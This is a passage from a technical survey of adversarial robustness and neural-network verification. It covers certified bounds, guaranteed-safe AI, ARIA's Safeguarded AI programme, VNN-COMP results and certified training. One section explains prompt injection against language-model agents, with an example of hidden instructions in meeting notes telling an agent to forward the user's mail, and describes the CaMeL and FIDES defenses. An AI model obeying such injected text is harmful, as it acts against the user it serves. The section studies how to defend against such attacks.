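Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this, and the paper includes his view. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often attackers are present. One defense without proofs broke even when attackers were present 7.1% of the time.

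The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that the ball was only ever a test case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy say they intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalize. The ball is also worth studying for reasons other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* observes that small changes can reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. And a network that fails inside the ball will also fail against an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content, because those changes include the tiny ones.

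This last argument is valid, but it doesn't establish anything about networks that pass. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defended MNIST network of the time, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and drew a line across each digit at a random position and angle. The median number of attempts before the network made a mistake was six. When they altered only background pixels, its accuracy fell to zero. The network had no certificate, but a certificate for that radius would not have covered these changes.

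The argument also assumes that both attackers know the same amount about the network. The standard attacker in this research has the network's weights, while a real one may get only a few queries before a website bans the account. A network can fail the standard test and still be good enough for such a site. The ball of small perturbations therefore seems to be a sound research benchmark but a weak basis for claims about security. Gilmer and colleagues similarly suggested presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning in general.

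### The sceptics in 2025 and 2026

By 2023 some sceptics had quantified their doubts. The FAR.AI paper gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it never would be. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. The estimates were subjective and covered robustness achieved with or without proofs.

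Two years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described even robustness within ℓp balls as "largely unsolved" after a decade of work on what they called a toy problem. Their paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, appeared at ICML 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, had helped defeat many of the early defenses. It mainly argues that research has moved from image classifiers to large language models (LLMs), where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

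An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label, and a program can count the successes. An attacker targeting a language model wants "harmful" text, which has no formal definition, and may type anything to get it. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output. That judge can be wrong or open to attack itself, and a defense that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test later. Automated attacks reliably find the weaknesses of image classifiers, but when the paper first came out, they were still worse than human experts at finding those of language models.

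Rando and colleagues concluded that there is "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" for language models, because certificates had relied on a clear objective and a bounded attacker. This is Shah's objection, now presented as a practical obstacle. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most certification methods either could not scale to large datasets or required substantial extra computation, and that a significant gap remained between what certificates prove and what attacks achieve. They expect the size of language models to make this worse.

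Cullen and colleagues worry more about how people use certificates. They argue that the word "guarantee" may lead an operator to neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater". Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, by showing where not to search. They agree that partial protection is better than none in principle, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They offer no measurements of how operators behave, so this part of their case is conjecture.

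None of these critics wants to abandon formal problems. Schwinn and colleagues call for smaller and more measurable ones, and Rando and colleagues argue that a field that makes no progress on carefully scoped problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. This is very nearly the old defense of the perturbation ball as a test case. Rando and colleagues also discuss a more optimistic view, that newer models are harder to attack and the field is already making progress. They accept that this may be true of average cases, but they saw barely any improvement in the worst case, which certificates were meant to cover.

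## The view that guarantees belong to small components and system design

A third group of researchers accepts much of what the sceptics say about large models but still wants proofs. They would prove properties of small networks with clearly defined jobs, or of the ordinary software around a large model, rather than certify the large model's behaviour as a whole. On this view, poor certified accuracy on ImageNet matters less than it seems, because an image classifier is only one part of a larger system.

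### Specifying the system instead of the network

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) made this case in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, whose first version dates from July 2016, almost a year before Goodfellow and Papernot's forecast. They start from the way engineers verify circuits and device drivers. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. It determines whether the property holds and, if not, usually produces an example of the failure.

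All of this is difficult for a self-driving car. It may be impossible even to list the variables that describe rush-hour traffic. Engineers usually deal with an uncertain environment by assuming it can do anything within broad limits, so that the proof covers more than can really happen. In traffic, this assumption would allow so many accidents that could not really happen that the verifier would mostly produce false alarms. It is also unclear how to write a specification for telling people apart from other objects.

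Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers specify what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, rather than specify the neural network's job. Such a requirement is easy to write down. They also propose working out which assumptions about the environment are sufficient for the proof, and having the car check that they still hold while it drives. They had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

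The distance rule still depends on the vision network. A car can't keep its distance from a cyclist it fails to detect, so a proof about the car needs some premise about what the network detects. Seshia and colleagues think that an approximate specification, inferred from data, could be enough for testing such a component. The proof about the car would then rest on a premise that engineers have tested but not proved. Stating the premise is still better than leaving it unstated, because the car can then monitor for signs that the premise no longer holds.

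### Collision avoidance in the air

The usual example of success is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose prototype networks Katz and colleagues verified. It advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table need less than 3 megabytes.

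Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in two situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The two sets of proofs took about 11 hours in total. For one network, they proved that it advises a strong right turn whenever a nearby aircraft approaches from the left. Another search found an input at which a network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the team planned to correct it by retraining the network.

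These results are broader than an image certificate, which covers only a ball around one picture. The proofs for ACAS Xu cover every encounter within a range of distances, angles and speeds, including those no one has simulated.

It was possible to write the specification because the inputs are physical quantities. "Directly ahead" corresponds to a range of angles, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "pedestrian". The developers also had the table, which gave a reference answer for each situation. Few other uses of neural networks have both advantages, and people often train a network because nobody can write down the right answers.

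Even here, the proofs did not establish safe flight. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. More importantly, each property concerns a single piece of advice, but an encounter involves a sequence of them, and every turn changes the next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a verification of this closed loop that found it unsafe. The result weakens the usual account of ACAS Xu as a success for verification, but it supports Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify the behaviour of the whole system.

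### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to AI systems in general, including highly autonomous ones. Its co-authors include Sanjit Seshia; Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex; and Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples.

A robustness certificate relates a network's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about how those outputs affect the world, which require three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the *verifier* provides either a proof that the system meets the specification or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

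Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from assumptions hidden in training data, through learned simulators, to models that human experts have fully audited and models formally derived from physics. For the verifier, they consider even automated attacks too weak and require at least a known limit on how much of the input space remains unexplored.

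The verifier can examine each output instead of the network that produced it, which avoids the proofs about large networks that sceptics think impossible. In one example, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier proves that both programs behave the same way. The model can be large and opaque because a bad translation fails the check.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy verified as safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is 0.01%, but about 37% if ε is 0.1%. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe backup.

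### Whether the difficulty has only moved

One objection is that a good enough world model or specification may be as hard to obtain as the original guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a simpler, measurable proxy for harm, which may work until a capable system optimizes against it.

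Another problem is that many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose specifying a set of things each person might do and proving safety for all of them. This keeps the proof valid, but it brings back the false alarms that worried Seshia and colleagues. If the people around a robot might do almost anything, very few useful actions will pass verification.

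Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. But the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use. They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. However, a verifier needs a more complete model than a planner does, because it has to account for everything that could go wrong and not only for what one plan will do. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can audit.

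The last reply from the proposal's supporters is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and a good reason to prefer explicit models where people can build them, but it doesn't make them easier to build. The proposal looks much more convincing for the modest tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues also list, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

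### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Defenses for language-model agents can avoid having to specify harm. An agent reads emails, files and web pages and can act through tools, for example by sending messages. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Training the model to ignore such instructions does not guarantee that it will. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead restricts what the text can cause, however the model interprets it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains this design and adds ways to verify an agent's plan before it runs.

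Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in some meeting notes and send the client a contract. CaMeL divides the work between two language models:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program that reads the notes, extracts an address and sends the contract.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. When it needs the address, it passes the notes to a second model that has no access to tools.
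3. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

An instruction in the notes to forward all the user's mail has no effect, because the only model that reads it can't add steps to the program. The notes could still trick that model into returning the attacker's address. But if the policy allows only certain people to read the contract, the interpreter will check the labels and refuse to send it to anyone else.

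The guarantee holds even if both models are easy to fool, but it depends on the interpreter working correctly and the policy being right. It doesn't establish that the plan does what the user wanted or that the extracted values are true. A hostile document can still produce a false date or a slanted summary wherever the policy lets the value through. The design also doesn't address harmful requests from the user, which refusal training and filters are meant to handle.

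*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES, a similar system, stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had appropriate policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES.

CaMeL only slightly reduces the number of tasks completed, although descriptions of the loss are imprecise. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. With policy checks off, the extra machinery in FIDES reduced performance by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. The likely reason is that a basic agent mixes untrusted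 text into everything it does, so strict rules block more of its actions.

These drawbacks are small compared with the accuracy that certified image classifiers lose. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CaMeL and FIDES guarantee something much narrower than correct answers. But their guarantees address an attack that people actually use, and can be stated without defining a perturbation ball.

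### The programme in 2026

The largest test of the guaranteed-safety agenda is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

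ARIA has since given up much of this plan. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped an £18 million effort to develop specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

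In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis from May 2026, new director Nora Ammann judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now mainly uses AI to verify other things, starting with software that has to withstand cyberattacks. By October it was funding eight such projects, on subjects including code on Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The programme has retreated from guarantees about what advanced AI will do and committed more strongly to proofs about ordinary components.

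AI theorem provers are the main reason for optimism. Formal proofs about software already worked, but they were extremely labor-intensive. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), estimates that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. Components like seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. ARIA argues that AI is now reducing that labor. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf language models produced programs with valid proofs in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they can probably do better now. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, simple program can check each proof.

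In that benchmark, however, the models received the specifications ready-made. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine. ARIA warns that specifications may be incomplete and threat models may omit real attacks. Its £20 million call therefore includes an independent team of attackers, who get one week in every eight to try to break what the other teams have verified.

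Better provers also help less with neural networks than with ordinary programs. Ammann thinks it may be infeasible to find a conventional proof that a network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable. She favours training a second network as a certificate. It would assign each state of the grid a number that always falls as the grid moves towards stability, much as a ball's height falls when it rolls into a bowl. Checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding it, but the check has to cover every state in a region, so it again requires proving bounds on a neural network's output over a continuous set of inputs.

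## How tightly a network's outputs can be bounded

It takes little work to compute some bound on a network's output. The optimists and the sceptics first disagree about whether a cheap bound can come close enough to the true value to prove anything. A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from −1 to 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

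Let s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂ be the inputs to the two ReLU neurons. The largest possible value of y is 2. If both neurons are active, y = s + t = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y equals s or t, neither of which can exceed 2. Suppose the network's label stays the same as long as y is below 2.5. The network is then robust on this whole square of inputs, but a verifier can only certify this by proving an upper bound below 2.5.

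### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues used for training, stores an interval for every neuron as a center μ and a half-width r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and constants b gives new centers Wμ + b and new half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The half-widths use absolute values because an uncertain input widens the interval whether its weight is positive or negative. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval.

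In the example, both inputs have center 0 and half-width 1. This gives s and t a center of 0 and a half-width of 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, each output lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is twice the true maximum, and the proof fails.

The intervals for the single neurons are exact, since s and t can each reach 2. But s reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and t only when x₂ is −1, so IBP is wrong to add the two maxima as if they could occur together. In a deep network, the same error can occur at every layer.

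Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound at the last layer by subtracting the class scores before bounding them. Suppose the rival class has the score y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t), which is at most 4, and the predicted class has the score ReLU(s), which is at least 0. Separate bounds allow the rival to lead by as much as 4 − 0 = 4. If the verifier subtracts the last layer's weights first, ReLU(s) cancels and only ReLU(t) remains, which is at most 2. This works because no ReLU comes between those weights and the scores.

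### The triangle relaxation

Wong and Kolter describe each neuron by inequalities that link its output to its input, which preserves some of the connections between neurons. Suppose a neuron's input v lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output z then satisfies three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

A ReLU neuron needs a relaxation only if the bounds on its input allow both negative and positive values. For such a neuron, the linear bounds on its output together enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over that input range.

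For both neurons in the example, l = −2 and u = 2. The third inequality becomes z₁ ≤ s/2 + 1 for the first neuron and z₂ ≤ t/2 + 1 for the second. Finding the largest z₁ + z₂ that satisfies all the inequalities is a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. Here the answer takes one line:

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (s + t)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels, but it is still too high to prove that y stays below 2.5. The linear program reaches 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, with both neurons outputting 1.5. The real neurons would output 1 each.

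That line of algebra also shows how a *dual solution* works. A dual solution is a list of nonnegative multipliers for the inequalities in the linear program. Multiplying true inequalities by nonnegative numbers and adding them gives another true inequality. If the sum has y on one side and a constant on the other, the constant is an upper bound on y. A poor choice of multipliers makes the bound looser but never false. For example, if we replace x₂ by 1 in s and by −1 in t instead of letting it cancel, we get 4, which is still a valid bound. The best multipliers give 3, the same value as the linear program.

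Wong and Kolter can set the multipliers by a fixed formula instead of running a solver, because the guarantee holds even if a solver could have found better ones.

A fixed formula for α can loosen the *lower* bound on y. The ReLU satisfies z ≥ αv for every α between 0 and 1, so a verifier can use any value in that range. The formula sets α = u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here, and gives y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. Setting α = 0 would give y ≥ 0, which is exact. IBP, though cruder, also gives this exact bound. CROWN, a later verifier, sets α separately for each neuron, and its extension α-CROWN improves these values with gradient ascent.

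### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that most fast verifiers of the time approximate a single problem, in which every neuron has the tightest convex relaxation possible for that neuron alone. For ReLU networks, this problem is the linear program with triangles. Better multipliers and slopes cannot make the bounds from these verifiers tighter than the solution to this problem, which is 3 in the example.

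Salman and colleagues proved that taking the dual of the original problem gives the same bound as relaxing the problem first and then taking the dual, even though the original problem still contains the true graph of each ReLU. Once a dual method has fixed its multipliers, each neuron becomes a separate small problem of maximizing a weighted sum of the neuron's input and output. A weighted sum over a shape made of straight lines is always largest at a corner, and the bent graph has the same three corners as the triangle around it. In the example, the weighted sum z − v/2 has a maximum of 1 on both the graph and the triangle, so both methods give y ≤ 1 + 1 + (s + t)/2 ≤ 3.

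To find out whether this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear program exactly. Before the verifier can bound the network's output, it must solve two linear programs for each neuron, one for the lower end of the neuron's range and one for the upper end. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. For ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they compared the largest radius the linear program could prove with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proven radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the proven radius.

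A stronger attack might have succeeded at a smaller radius, so these ratios don't measure looseness alone. A comparison with an exact solver separates the two effects. One MNIST network, adversarially trained at a radius of 0.1, had only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With an hour per image, the exact solver showed that the network's true error under attack was between 16.3% and 34.4%. The best triangle relaxation could prove only that the error was at most 61.6%, and Wong and Kolter's fast method gave a bound of 71.3%. At least 27 percentage points of the relaxation's bound were therefore looseness.

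The result was very different for a network of the same shape that the group had trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. Its true error at the same radius was 14.5%, and the relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.2%. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, also concludes from theoretical analysis that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network. The barrier therefore matters most for certifying existing networks, and Salman and colleagues note that it need not prevent certified training.

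### Relaxations that avoid the barrier

The convex relaxation barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes each ReLU as a function of all the individual inputs to that sum.

In the example, the first neuron's output z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can't exceed x₁ + 1, because x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ is at least −1. Similarly, it can't exceed x₂ + 1. The triangle's upper bound, z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of these two bounds, so it is weaker than using both. The second neuron satisfies z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ by the same reasoning. Adding this to z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ gives y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

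The drawback is the number of inequalities. A neuron with two inputs needs two of this kind, but one with ten inputs may need 1,260, and one with a hundred may need about 5 × 10³⁰. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that a verifier never has to list them all. It can start with a few, solve the problem, look for the inequality that the solution violates most, add it, and solve the problem again. Each search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

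Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a faster version that works by propagation, as CROWN does. On a standard set of test networks, it verified more images than the full linear program with triangles, which no method subject to the barrier can beat. The barrier therefore limits one family of fast bounds, and other fast bounds can be tighter. But they also point out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than exact verification. Their relaxation is the tightest possible for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently. From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons and do not vary independently, so errors can build up again.

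Other methods relax several neurons together. A joint relaxation of the two neurons in the example could include the inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 from the start. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues say such methods need more computation than their own, yet their own certified more images in several of their comparisons. The barrier also does not apply to the semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues. According to Tang, earlier researchers had proved this relaxation tight for networks with a single layer but thought it unlikely to be tight for networks with several. Salman and colleagues saw no clear way to extend it to other common operations, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values.

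### Branch and bound

A verifier can also get an exact answer by splitting undecided neurons into an active and an inactive case, as Reluplex does. The example has four combinations of cases, with a maximum of 2 in three and 0 in the fourth. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each additional undecided neuron.

*Branch and bound* reduces the cost by using a cheap relaxation to close cases early. To prove that y stays below 2.5, it could proceed as follows:

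1. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3 for the whole square. This is too high, so the verifier splits on the sign of s.
2. If s is negative, the first neuron puts out 0. The relaxation gives y ≤ t/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which closes this case without a split on t.
3. If s is positive, the first neuron puts out s itself. The relaxation gives y ≤ s + t/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits on the sign of t.
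4. If t is negative, y = s ≤ 2. If t is positive, y = s + t = 2x₁ ≤ 2. Both cases are closed, and the proof is complete.

The verifier has closed three cases instead of four. In a larger network, closing one case early can save it from examining millions of others, so tighter relaxations remain useful in an exact search. With the relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, this proof would need no splits.

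A verifier can also split the range of an input. If it cuts the range of x₂ into pieces of width w, even IBP gives a bound of 2 + w on each piece, so five pieces of width 0.4 are enough for the proof. Splitting works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but it is impractical for an ImageNet photograph, where halving every range once would produce about 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

The most successful branch-and-bound verifier is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The team describes how it works in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The α part optimizes the slopes of the lower lines. The β part includes the conditions from the splits, such as "s is positive", in the same backward pass, so the verifier can bound many cases quickly on a graphics processor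 without calling a solver for each. The verifier also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. In 2025 the team added a step that discards parts of a case as soon as they are proven safe, which cut the running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, has taken place every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. All entrants run on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025 α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from logic solvers.

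It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. This figure is somewhat flattering, because almost a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The results for individual sets of tasks are more informative:

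| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
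| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu. Reluplex needed hours or days for some of the benchmark's properties. In 2026, three verifiers decided all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

VGG16 is a full-sized ImageNet network, so verifiers have in some sense reached the scale that Wong and Kolter doubted exact solvers would ever reach. But the 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and Ladner and colleagues do not say how large the changes are. A small enough change leaves few neurons undecided, which can make the proof easy even for a huge network. The result therefore shows that the software can process a network of this size, but it does not establish a useful certified accuracy on ImageNet.

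The residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, are a better test of how well verifiers handle difficult tasks. They have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and the organizers removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify. Within 100 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN still decided 80% of the CIFAR-100 tasks and 89% of the tasks from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. However, these networks were also trained with CROWN's bounds, so the results are little evidence of how α,β-CROWN would perform on networks that weren't trained for verification.

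Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and splitting a neuron into two cases does not make such a product linear. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG16. Their designers simplified them for verification, and they label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 tasks.

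Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The proofs may be correct, but this set of tasks can't confirm them, because the designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example. A verifier that always returned "robust" would also score 200. On other tasks, the organizers penalized ACT for ten incorrect results.

For larger transformers, researchers have bounded only parts of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In that paper, CROWN gave better results than IBP on small models but worse results on GPT-2, so a method's ranking on small networks may not hold for large ones.

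The entry SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much the search contributes. It runs an attack and then computes α-CROWN's bounds, but it never splits a case. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the difference arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and because easy images were removed from several sets of tasks.

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it decided 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner. This supports the hope of Kohli and colleagues that AI would take over part of the work of building verifiers. But AI has not yet extended what verifiers can handle, since Vibecheck solved slightly fewer of the VGG16 and transformer tasks than α,β-CROWN and only one more of the TinyImageNet tasks.

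Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. The organizers penalized NeuralSAT 94 times for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. They eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

A 2026 benchmark measured how often the search runs out of time on networks trained for certification. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on six networks, and 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out. The problem was worst for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, which had a certified accuracy of 60.3% with 14.3% of the images undecided. A narrower network had 66.0% with 6.6% undecided, so the results can't determine which of the two is more robust. At a radius of 8/255, loose bounds hardly matter. The narrower network for that radius had a certified accuracy of 35.5% with 1.3% undecided, so even a perfect verifier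 could not have raised the figure above 37%.

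## Certified training from interval bounds to SABR and TAPS, and its plateau

Since better verifiers can add little on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, any large gain must come from better networks. Certified training, which trains a network to minimize an upper bound on its worst-case loss, raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22% to 32% during 2018 and to 35% by 2021. For the kind of network that most of this research uses, that figure has hardly improved since.

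### How a bound becomes a training loss

Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the correct class scores well above the others. With two classes it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. If the correct class scores 3 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.13.

Suppose the image can be anything in a ball, and a verifier bounds the correct class's score between 1 and 5 and the rival's between −1 and 3. In the worst case, m is 1 − 3 = −2 and the loss is about 2.13. The verifier computes these bounds from the weights by simple arithmetic, so training can adjust the weights to reduce the worst-case loss as it does the ordinary loss. Once the worst-case m is above zero, the network is certified on that image. With more classes, the loss uses the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other class's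 score.

Wong and Kolter did this with the triangle relaxation, which gave them a proven error of at most 5.8% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. When they trained the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, their proven error was lower than that group's, but their error on unaltered images was higher, an early sign that certified training reduces ordinary accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues used the cruder interval bounds and kept the ordinary loss as part of the total:

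L = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 during training, while the radius rises slowly from 0 to its target. At radius 0 the two losses are identical, so the network begins with ordinary learning. If training started at the full radius, the random initial weights would produce enormous intervals. The easiest way to narrow them is to shrink the weights, which also erases the differences between images. A network that gives all ten classes the same score has a worst-case loss of only log 10, or about 2.3, and training could settle there. Gowal and colleagues found that increasing the radius gradually was necessary for good results.

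Researchers have since shortened this phase by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing at each layer, but it still takes up much of the training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) raises the radius during 80 of the 160 training epochs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

Training with interval bounds was also fast. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. The triangle method needed two minutes, even with random projections.

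On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues cut the proven error from the random-projection method's 78.22% to 67.96%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, they cut it from 19.32% to 8.05%. The triangle method was still better on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, with a proven error of 46.11% against their 49.98%.

Their network for downscaled ImageNet images classified only 16% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51% for the same design trained ordinarily. Most of its proven error of 93.87% therefore came from misclassifying unaltered images, rather than from attacks or imprecision in the proof.

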